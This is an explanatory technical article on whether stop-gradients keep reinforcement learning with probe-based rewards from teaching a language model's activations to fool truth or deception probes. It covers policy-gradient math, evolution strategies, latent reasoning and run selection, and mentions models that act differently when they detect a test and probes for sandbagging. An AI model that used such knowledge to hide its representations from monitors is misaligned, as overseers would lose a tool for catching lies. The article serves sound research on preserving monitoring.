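# Why stop-gradient does not shield a policy's internal representations from reinforcement learning

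## Rewarding a model for what a probe reads inside it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. Developers usually finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most scoring rules use only the text. Some use the network's internal state, through a small classifier that estimates, for example, whether the network represents its own claim as false. The danger is that training may change the internal state the classifier depends on without changing the behaviour. A common precaution is a stop-gradient, an instruction that keeps the training algorithm from differentiating through the classifier. Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much protection this gives, partly because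 a few basic terms were used loosely.

### The policy and its activations

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the network passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector based on the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

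The vectors inside the network are called activations, and one of them is usually written $h$. In a typical model, $h$ has thousands of entries for each token at each layer. Its value depends on the text and on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In reinforcement learning, the name for the model in training is the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, defines it as a probability distribution over the texts the model may write. The notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with text $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

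$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A rollout is one text sampled from this distribution during training. Throughout, "policy" means the distribution and "network" means the thing that computes it. The distinction matters because two networks can give the same probability to every possible text and still have very different activations.

### A probe for false claims

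Suppose a prompt asks where Marie Curie was born. Some rollouts answer Warsaw, which is correct, and others answer Paris. A developer wants a score that is high for the rollouts that answer Paris, without looking up the birthplace.

A linear probe computes such a number from the activations:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of coefficients, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If $h$ had only three entries, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, with $w = (0.8, 0.3, -0.4)$ and $b = -0.5$, the score would be $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.6$. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score $s$ into a probability, here about 0.65. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses this form, with a separate $w$ and $b$ for each layer, to predict whether a model is about to answer "True" or "False".

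The coefficients come from labelled examples. Keller and Eisenmann recount that Bürger and colleagues ran language models on a set of true and false statements, recorded the activations, and fitted a linear classifier to predict which statements were true. Activations from the middle layers of small models worked best. With some extra processing of the activations, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous test statements.

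Such a probe's score is closer to a measure of what the model "believes" than of what is true. "Belief" here means only an internal state that a classifier can read. The probe's labels come from the world, but its only input is the network's internal state. If a network has learned a wrong date as firmly as its right ones, its activations on that date will probably resemble those on a true statement, and the probe will not flag the error. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) accept this interpretation and treat the probe's output as a degree of belief. They consider the interpretation better supported when changing the activation also changes what the model writes.

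### Why take a reward from the inside

Tests can quickly check a program, but no such test exists for a sentence about somebody's life. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of its paper by Prasad and colleagues, verifying a biographical claim takes a human expert or a language model with web search, and both are too slow and expensive for the number of rollouts that reinforcement learning uses. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per entry of $h$.

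For safety research, cost is a smaller motive than finding out whether a model believes what it says. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) separates falsehoods that a model produces because it lacks knowledge from those that it apparently knows to be false and produces anyway. The paper aims for a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement. The two kinds of falsehood look identical in the output, so a fact-checker would mark both wrong without telling them apart, and could not help with a question that nobody can yet answer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use honesty as their motivating example for this reason. Outputs alone give little evidence of whether a model is answering truthfully, so they propose using a lie-detecting probe's score as a penalty in training.

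The same problem arises with a model's reasons for acting. Suppose a software agent leaves a confidential file unopened because its activations represent the situation as a test. Its log matches that of an agent that would have left the file unopened anyway. A grader who sees only the logs gives both full marks, but a probe for "this is a test" might distinguish them.

But developers also want to use probes as monitors that raise an alarm when a finished model lies. Wehner and Fritz invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they report that training against interpretability tools is nicknamed "The Most Forbidden Technique". If training moves the network's representation of falsehood to somewhere the probe does not detect it, the developer loses both the reward signal and the alarm, even as the probe's readings improve.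 This makes any method that uses the probe's score without altering the activations appealing.

### From a score to a change in the weights

A reward is a single number attached to a rollout. In the Curie example, let the reward be $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probe's probability that the claim is false. Four rollouts with $p$ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

To separate the better rollouts from the worse ones, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, often the average reward for the same prompt. Here the average is 0.5, so the differences, called advantages, are +0.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. A policy-gradient method then changes the weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the change. Lambert also describes a variant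 that leaves each rollout out of its own baseline. The best rollout would then have a baseline of about 0.37 and an advantage of about 0.53, and the order of the four would stay the same.

In practice the reward would need other terms, such as a score for helpfulness. Otherwise a policy that leaves out Curie's birthplace would earn a high reward.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting from the model it started as. A frozen copy of that starting model, the reference model, assigns its own probability to each rollout, and the penalty grows with the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

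$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over rollouts $y$ from the policy. If the policy gives a text a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.005, that text contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical. It compares probabilities of texts and has no term for the activations. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models switch the penalty off.

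### Stop-gradients and three places for the probe

The gradient of a number is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the number changes as that weight changes slightly. Software computes it by working backwards through every operation that produced the number. A stop-gradient interrupts this process. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical library from Google, the function returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. For example, $x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$ has a value of 9 and a slope of 6. With a stop-gradient around one of the two factors, the value is still 9, but the slope falls to 3 because only the other factor is treated as variable. PyTorch, another widely used library, calls the operation "detaching", so a probe behind a stop-gradient is often called a detached probe.

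There are three main ways to bring a probe's score into training.

| Design | Whose activations the probe reads | How the score enters | Does a gradient pass through the probe into the policy's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the loss | The network in training | As a term in a differentiable loss | Yes |
| Live reader | The network in training | As a number in the reward | No |
| Frozen reader | A fixed copy of the original model, which reads the policy's text | As a number in the reward | No |

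A loss is a quantity that training makes as small as possible by following its gradient downhill. Wehner and Fritz, whose probe detects toxic language, write theirs as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the training text badly and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the probe. Transferred to the running example, the second term supplies, for every weight in the network, the direction that lowers $p$ on the very sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris". Nothing in that term requires the sentence to change. Wehner and Fritz hold $w$ and $b$ fixed during training, but a fixed probe is not a frozen reader, since the network that supplies $h$ keeps moving.

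With a live reader, the probe reads the same activations, but the algorithm receives only a score for each rollout, such as 0.9 or 0.1. With a frozen reader, the policy writes a text, a frozen copy of the policy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues train this way and call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. A refreshed reader is also a copy, but the developer reloads it from recent checkpoints of the policy, so it follows the policy's changes with a delay.

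### The tempting inference

A probe in the loss pushes on the policy's activations. A frozen reader differs from such a probe in two ways: it blocks the gradient, and it reads a different network. Goodfire argues that because no gradient can flow through the probes in its frozen reader, the policy learns to produce tokens that score well and does not learn activations that fool the probe. But if the policy's activations do survive training, the missing gradient may not be the reason, since the reader also differs in which network it reads.

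*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that blocking the gradient is enough to protect the representations when a probe reads the live policy. The post argues that reinforcement learning exists for problems with no usable gradient and finds high-reward behaviour by sampling. Removing the probe's gradient therefore slows the search but doesn't change what is rewarded, so a lie that the probe misses still earns more than one it catches. A commenter replied that the reward favours texts on which the probe doesn't fire, but doesn't favour activations that avoid triggering the probe once the text is given. The reply adds that one can rotate all the vectors inside a network and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output probability.

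Part of the disagreement is over the word "policy". The post uses it to mean the network, which includes the activations, while the reply uses it to mean the distribution over texts. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether training changes the activations. The rotation proves that activations can change while the texts stay the same, but since the same weights produce both, it does not prove that training will leave the activations unchanged.

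Suppose training on the Curie prompt lowers the probe's average score. The cause may be text-driven, meaning that the policy now writes "Warsaw", or still writes "Paris" but in a phrasing that happens to score lower. Or it may be weight-driven, meaning that the same sentence about Paris scores lower because the network processes it differently. A stop-gradient rules out one calculation by which training could cause a weight-driven drop. It leaves open what other pressure training puts on the activations, since every update still changes the weights that produce them. A frozen reader, which is a copy of the network with fixed weights, gives the sentence about Paris the same score throughout training, so processing that sentence differently doesn't increase the policy's reward. But the policy's own network still changes, and a monitor would have to read that network after training.

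## The mathematics: what a stop-gradient removes and what it leaves

With a live reader, a rollout's reward depends on the text and on what the network computes while it processes that text. Write the reward as $R(y, h_\theta(y))$, where $h_\theta(y)$ stands for the activations that a network with weights $\theta$ produces on text $y$. The prompt stays fixed, so the notation leaves it out. Training tries to raise the average reward:

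$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y, h_\theta(y))\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y, h_\theta(y))$$

The weights determine both the probability of each text and the activations that the probe scores. The effect of a stop-gradient depends on which of these the training algorithm differentiates.

### Splitting the gradient

The product rule gives one sum for each place:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R \, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \, \nabla_\theta R$$

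No program can add up all possible texts, so both sums have to become averages over rollouts. The right-hand sum already is one, since each text counts in proportion to its probability. The left-hand sum needs a trick. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ equals $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the missing factor $\pi$ appears. In the right-hand sum the text stays fixed while the weights change, so the reward can change only through the activations. The result is

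$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{indirect term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

The indirect term makes high-scoring texts more probable, and it depends on the reward's value but not its gradient. The direct term raises the scores of those same texts by backpropagating the probe's gradient $\partial R/\partial h$ to the weights.

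A toy policy with two weights completely separates the gradient term that a stop-gradient removes from the one it leaves. The policy answers the Curie question with either "Warsaw" or "Paris". The weight $u$ sets the probability $q$ of "Paris", and the weight $v$ sets the probe's estimate $p$ that the Paris sentence is false, each through a sigmoid function. The reward is a fixed 0.9 for "Warsaw" and $1 - p$ for "Paris". With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, the average reward is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$.

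For $u$, the slope of $\log \pi$ is $+0.5$ on "Paris" and $-0.5$ on "Warsaw". The indirect term is therefore $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.175$, and lowering $u$, which means writing "Paris" less often, raises the reward. The direct term for $u$ is zero. For $v$ it is the other way round. Changing $v$ alters neither answer's probability, so the indirect term is zero, while the direct term is $0.5 \times (-0.8 \times 0.2) = -0.08$. Lowering $v$ also raises the reward, but it does so by making a false sentence look true to the probe. An algorithm that follows the full gradient moves both weights. One that computes only the indirect term teaches the policy to write "Warsaw" and leaves $v$ where it was. (In a real network most weights affect both the text and the activations, so the separation is never this clean.)

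The indirect term is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the method REINFORCE and proved that its average update points along the gradient of expected reward. He showed that this holds for every weight, including those of the hidden units, even when the hidden units are deterministic and only the output is random, as in a language model. But he assumed that the environment assigns the reward in response to the network's output. A live probe breaks that assumption, because the reward for a fixed text changes whenever the weights do. REINFORCE then follows only part of the gradient of $J$, because each update treats the current score of every text as fixed, even though the scores change by the next update.

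*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) covers the general case. It represents any computation as a graph whose nodes are either deterministic functions or random draws. Its theorem gives the gradient of an expected cost as two sums. The first takes each random draw that the weights influence and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the costs downstream of it. The second, the direct term, adds the gradients of all costs that the weights reach through an unbroken chain of differentiable functions. A reward computed from the text alone has no such chain, because sampling the tokens breaks it. A live probe adds a chain from the weights to the activations to the score, which introduces the direct term. Baird and Moore's earlier *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* gives an update with both parts, for an error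 measure that may itself depend on the weights. When the error is just the reward received, this update reduces to REINFORCE.

### What the training algorithms compute

The common algorithms for language models differ mainly in the number by which they multiply $\nabla \log \pi$.

| Algorithm | What multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi$ |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The reward minus a baseline |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | The reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt |
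| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | An advantage, usually estimated with the help of a learned value model, times the ratio of new to old probability, with a limit on that ratio |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | The reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, times the same limited ratio |

Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average, since the probabilities of all texts sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = \nabla \sum_y \pi = 0$. In the toy policy, a baseline of 0.55 turns the rewards 0.2 and 0.9 into advantages of $-0.35$ and $+0.35$, and the indirect term is still $-0.175$. The other refinements also affect only the multiplier. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across its datasets and base models.

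In every row of the table, the reward is a number that the program records after the rollout. Schulman and colleagues describe how software can build a "surrogate" function whose derivative is the gradient estimate. The function multiplies each log-probability by a sampled cost, which it treats as a constant, and adds a separate term for any cost that depends on the weights through a differentiable chain. Policy-gradient code for language models includes the product but not the separate term. The code therefore already treats the probe's score as a constant, and adding a stop-gradient to the score leaves the update exactly the same.

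*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) applies this argument to probes. According to a 2026 literature review on LessWrong, the paper proves that in policy-gradient methods with a single number as reward, a probe penalty in the reward only rescales the advantages of different rollouts, so no term in the gradient passes through the probe. The penalty can make rollouts that trigger the probe less likely, but it does not teach the policy to produce the same rollouts with different activations. The derivation above supports these claims for one kind of update. Researchers dispute how much the result matters over a long training run.

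The direct term is absent because the policy is trained with a policy gradient, and it would be absent even if the probe were not detached with a stop-gradient.

### A precedent: the KL penalty

Omitting the direct term can be a harmful approximation. The KL penalty is a test case because it, too, is part of the reward and depends on the weights. *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that this dependence gives the penalty a different gradient from that of the ordinary return.

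Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared putting the penalty in the reward with putting it in the loss. In the reward, behind a stop-gradient, the penalty contributes only its indirect term, while in the loss it contributes only its direct term, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling of text. They combined each placement with two ways of estimating the penalty from a rollout. The plain estimate is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A less noisy estimate, K3, adds $r - 1$ to the log-ratio, where $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The added term averages to zero, so both estimates are correct on average. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems.

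| Estimate | Indirect term only (in the reward) | Direct term only (in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | Correct gradient on average; stable training | Wrong gradient; unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Wrong gradient; stable training |

The plain log-ratio works in the reward because its direct term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]$, is zero. For the same reason, it provides no useful gradient in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) tested this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, using small distributions for which they could compute the exact answer. The divergence they were trying to minimize increased, probably because the updates were pure noise.

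K3 has a direct term that does not vanish. Tang and Munos show that this term equals the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. For a single draw, removing the term with a stop-gradient therefore leaves the gradient of the intended divergence minus the gradient of the swapped one. The resulting penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model as measured by the intended divergence and pushes it away as measured by the swapped one, which may be why training collapsed.

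Like K3, a probe's score has a direct term that need not average to zero, and in the toy policy the average was $-0.08$. Because the stop-gradient drops this term, training with a live reader does not follow the gradient of its own average reward. This omission is a bug in the KL penalty, but with a probe it provides whatever protection the activations have.

### Where a stop-gradient changes something

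*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, another LessWrong post, points out that putting a probe's score in the loss gives the network a strong signal on how to break the probe. If the loss contains $\lambda\, p(h)$ and a stop-gradient makes the software treat $h$ as constant, the term's gradient with respect to the policy's weights is zero, just as if the developer had deleted the term. So a stop-gradient cannot turn a probe loss into a safer training signal.

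A stop-gradient on $h$ is useful when the developer trains the probe alongside the policy. It lets the probe's classification loss adapt the probe's coefficients to the activations without also changing the network to make the concept easier to read.

In PPO, a value model learns to predict the reward, including the probe's score. If it shares layers with the policy, the gradient of its prediction error also trains those layers, favouring activations from which the value model can predict the score. This gradient doesn't pass through the probe, so a stop-gradient on the score doesn't affect it. Only a stop-gradient between the shared layers and the value model's output would block it.

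A coding mistake can also let a gradient flow through the score. Suppose a programmer computes the score $R$ in the same differentiable calculation as $\log \pi$, forgets to detach it, and maximizes $R \log \pi$. The gradient then includes an extra term, $\log \pi \, \nabla R$, which pushes the activations towards lower reward because $\log \pi$ is negative. If the code uses PPO's ratio instead of the logarithm and holds the baseline constant, the extra term at the start of an update is $\nabla R$, exactly the direct term. A stop-gradient prevents this leak, but the leak cannot occur in training code that stores rewards as plain numbers.

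### Why some changes receive no push

The best argument that a stop-gradient protects representations starts from a rotation that a commenter raised against *No, detached linear probes won't save us*. In a two-dimensional example, a network's activation on the Paris sentence is $h = (2, 1)$. The next layer applies coefficients $k = (0, 1)$ to it, and the probe applies $w = (1, 0)$ with no constant. The next layer receives $k \cdot h = 1$, and the probe's score is $w \cdot h = 2$, a probability of 0.88 that the claim is false. If the weights change so that both $h$ and $k$ turn by 90 degrees, the activation becomes $(-1, 2)$ and the next layer's coefficients become $(-1, 0)$. The next layer still receives 1, so nothing downstream changes. But the probe's coefficients have not changed, so its score falls to $-1$ and its probability to 0.27.

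Suppose the weights of a whole network move in a direction $d$ along such a rotation. Every text keeps its probability, so the slope of every log-probability in that direction is zero:

$$d \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = 0 \quad \text{for every text } y$$

A policy-gradient update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it has no component along $d$ either. This holds for every batch, however small, and for every reward, even one that strongly favours fooling the probe. The direct term usually does have a component along $d$, because turning the activations changes the probe's score. If the probe were in the loss, gradient descent would therefore immediately follow $d$ to fool it.

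Most changes to a network's activations also shift some output probabilities a little. The argument weakens gradually for these. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average push along any direction $d$ obeys

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[A \; d \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(d \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y))^2\right]}$$

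where $A$ is the advantage. The last factor measures how strongly a step along $d$ changes the log-probabilities of the texts. If a typical change is 0.01 per unit step and a typical advantage is 0.35, the push is at most 0.0035, however much the step would move the probe. A large representational change with almost no effect on the text therefore gets almost no encouragement. But the bound limits one step, and a small push in a consistent direction can add up over thousands of them.

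Practical optimizers also turn the exact zero into a nonzero value. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. For example, the gradient $(1, -0.1)$ has a dot product of zero with the direction $d = (0.1, 1)$. Adam's first step rescales the gradient to about $(1, -1)$, whose dot product with $d$ is $-0.9$, so the update has a component along $d$ even though the gradient had none.

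Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, has a more limited effect. It does not push along a pure rotation, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Doubling an activation and halving the coefficients that read it also preserves the network's output, but it changes the sum of squares. Weight decay therefore does push along such rescalings, which also change a probe's score.

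Adam and weight decay can make the activations drift, which may raise or lower the probe's score, but neither uses the probe's gradient, so the drift isn't directed toward fooling it. A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds. Ordinary policy-gradient training can disturb these representations, but it doesn't optimize them against the probe along directions that leave the text unchanged.

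### When the network samples its own activations

All of this assumes that the activations follow deterministically from the text, which is not true of some recent models. In latent reasoning, a model feeds vectors back into itself between the question and the answer instead of writing its intermediate steps as words. *SLPO* (2026) explains that if the model computes these vectors deterministically, they have no probabilities for a policy gradient to raise. A common solution is to add random noise to each vector. This makes the vectors part of what the policy samples, so their probability density enters $\log \pi$.

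For a vector entry $h$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is $(h - \mu)/\sigma^2$, a formula Williams gave for noisy units. Suppose $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, and the probe-based reward is $1 - 0.3h$. Two samples at 1.5 and 2.5 earn 0.55 and 0.25, so their advantages are $+0.15$ and $-0.15$. Multiplying each advantage by its log-density gradient, $-2$ and $+2$, gives $-0.3$ both times, which is exactly the slope of the reward. The algorithm recovers the probe's slope from the rewards of nearby activations, without differentiating the probe. A stop-gradient doesn't block this pressure on the activations, because it comes through the indirect term.

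Researchers have already developed most of the methods needed for this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes earlier methods that add Gaussian noise to latent vectors and train them with GRPO, and its own method rewards the coherence of the latent reasoning as well as the correctness of the answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) holds one sampled latent thought fixed, generates several answers from it, and uses their average reward to compute a separate advantage for that thought. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) treats the latent vectors as parameters and adjusts them with REINFORCE while the model works on a problem. It uses the model's average confidence as the reward, even though the method cannot differentiate that confidence with respect to the vectors.

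These methods are not easy to run. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that applying GRPO directly to latent reasoning is unstable, partly because noise moves the vectors into regions the network does not normally use. Its remedy is to mask the advantages of invalid samples and restrict the noise to one side. None of these methods rewards a lie-detecting probe, but a developer who added a live probe's score to such a reward would be training the sampled vectors to satisfy the probe. Activations computed without noise would keep the weaker protection described above.

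### Evolution strategies

A policy gradient explores by sampling different texts from one set of weights. Evolution strategies explore by changing the weights. The algorithm makes $N$ copies of the network, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ of scale $\sigma$ to the weights of each, measures each copy's reward $R_n$, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n \, \varepsilon_n$$

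Here $\alpha$ is the step size. For small noise, a copy's expected reward is about $J(\theta) + \sigma \, \varepsilon_n \cdot \nabla J$, and averaging its product with $\varepsilon_n$ gives $\sigma \nabla J$. This contains the full gradient of $J$, including the direct term. The method cannot leave that term out, because each perturbed copy produces both the text and the activations that the probe reads.

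In the toy policy, raising $v$ by 0.5 lowers the average reward from 0.55 to about 0.516, and lowering it by 0.5 raises the reward to about 0.596. The difference across this interval, $-0.08$, is the direct term that the policy gradient missed. The rotation argument fails in the same way, because copies whose activations happen to rotate away from the probe write the same text but earn more reward, so the original's parameters move toward theirs.

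Until recently this had little practical importance for language models, because searching billions of weights with random noise looked hopeless. Earlier implementations evaluated 10,000 or more copies for networks of at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues adjusted every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. They used the Countdown task, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 20.1% for PPO and 32.5% for the better of two GRPO settings. A 7-billion-weight model rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO, the best alternative at that size. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the method to train a model's knowledge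 of its own abilities, because the reward depends on how the model's direct answer to a question relates to what it separately says about that answer.

Neither project put a live probe in the reward. Qiu and colleagues also report that, with rewards computed from text, evolution strategies exploited flaws in the reward less often than reinforcement learning did, and they suggest that optimizing a whole population of networks is harder to game. Their design could make a live probe more exposed, however, because each copy writes its most probable answer without random sampling. Small noise in the weights will therefore often leave the text unchanged. A text-based reward gives all such copies the same score, while a live probe still ranks them by their activations. The most consistent signal in the reward might then come from changes in activations that don't affect the text.

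### Choosing among runs

Developers who use a pure policy gradient still train with several random seeds and learning rates, save checkpoints, and choose which results to keep. If they keep those with a high average reward, and the reward includes a live probe's score, they are comparing values of $J$ itself. This selection favours both truer texts and activations that raise the probe's score, although no gradient in any run contained the direct term.

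Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the general effect in a much simpler setting. In their game, an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point in the next round. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns $-0.5$. The agents learned by REINFORCE with a discount rate of zero, which counts only the current round's reward. The gradient therefore omitted the benefit of cooperation, much as it omits the direct term for a live probe. As expected, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

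The experimenters then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's learning rule had not changed. Large populations contain more agents that cooperate by chance, and frequent copying lets those agents spread.

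To counter this, the team rotated agents through different copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation mostly benefited whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell nearly to its original level, except with populations of 10 and copying at every step, where it still reached 20%. In a separate test without an outer loop, 10 of 30 agents that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also came to cooperate most of the time. This required carefully chosen starting conditions, but it is a reason not to assume that a proof about policy gradients applies to other learning algorithms.

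A second environment simulated a news service whose recommendations change its readers' interests. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and selected the recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection increased the shift only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Rotation did not help in this environment.

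Krueger and colleagues used tiny agents and no probes, so their results are weak evidence of how fast selection would corrupt a language model's activations. As a rough estimate for a single choice, suppose eight runs write equally truthful text, but the probe's contribution to their average reward varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best run gains about 0.03. That is small compared with what thousands of gradient steps can do. Population-based training, however, repeats the choice throughout the run and copies the winners' weights, so small gains can accumulate. Choosing the learning rate or the KL penalty by reward works more slowly, by favouring settings under which the activations tend to drift in ways the probe doesn't detect. Developers can avoid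 this by choosing runs and settings on a measure that excludes the live probe's score.

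## How reward still reaches the activations: choice of text and shared weights

In the toy policy that answered the Curie question, one weight set the answer and another set the probe's score, so the indirect term never changed the score. A language model's weights are not divided this way. Even without a direct term, the probe's readings can change because the policy writes different texts, which produce different activations, or because an update changes how the network processes the same text.

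### Choice of text

With fixed weights, the prompt and the tokens so far determine the activations. A policy that chooses its tokens therefore also chooses its activations, and rewarding certain activations rewards the texts that produce them.

Suppose the policy can give three answers to the Curie question, and the reward is again one minus the probe's probability that the claim is false.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
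|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.48 |
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.32 |
| "Paris, by some accounts" | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.08 |

The average reward is 0.42, so the update favours the truth and, slightly, the hedged falsehood. Once "Warsaw" becomes common enough to lift the average above 0.5, the hedged answer has a negative advantage and starts to disappear. But if the policy never samples "Warsaw", the average cannot rise above 0.5, and the hedged falsehood displaces the plain one. In both cases the network may process each sentence exactly as before.

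Probes depend heavily on wording. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, and filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 points is no better than guessing. The result suggests that a policy could lower its probe score considerably by leaving such tokens out, though the experiment did not train a policy to do so.

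Earlier words also affect the activations on later ones. If a rollout opens with "In this alternate history", the probe may give a lower score to the sentence about Paris that follows, even though that sentence has not changed. A comparison "on identical text" therefore has to keep everything before the sentence the same, including the prompt.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when the reward arrives only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of which tokens earned the reward. If a hedge lowers the probe's score, the update reinforces the hedge and the false claim next to it equally. GRPO can separate their effects only through other rollouts in which the hedge and the claim occur separately.

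### Shared weights

A policy-gradient update changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ are the rollouts, $A_i$ their advantages and $\eta$ the step size, which here includes the division by the number of rollouts. Now take any fixed text $x$, such as the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" after its prompt, and let $s(x)$ be the probe's score on it. For a small step, the change in the score is the score's slope times the change in the weights:

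$$s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x) \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta s(x)$$

Each dot product measures how much the weight changes that make rollout $y_i$ more likely also raise the score on $x$, which need not be one of the rollouts. The formula contains the probe's gradient, $\nabla_\theta s(x)$, but the training algorithm never computes it. The rewards and rollouts determine the step, and the probe's gradient only describes how that step changes the score as a side effect.

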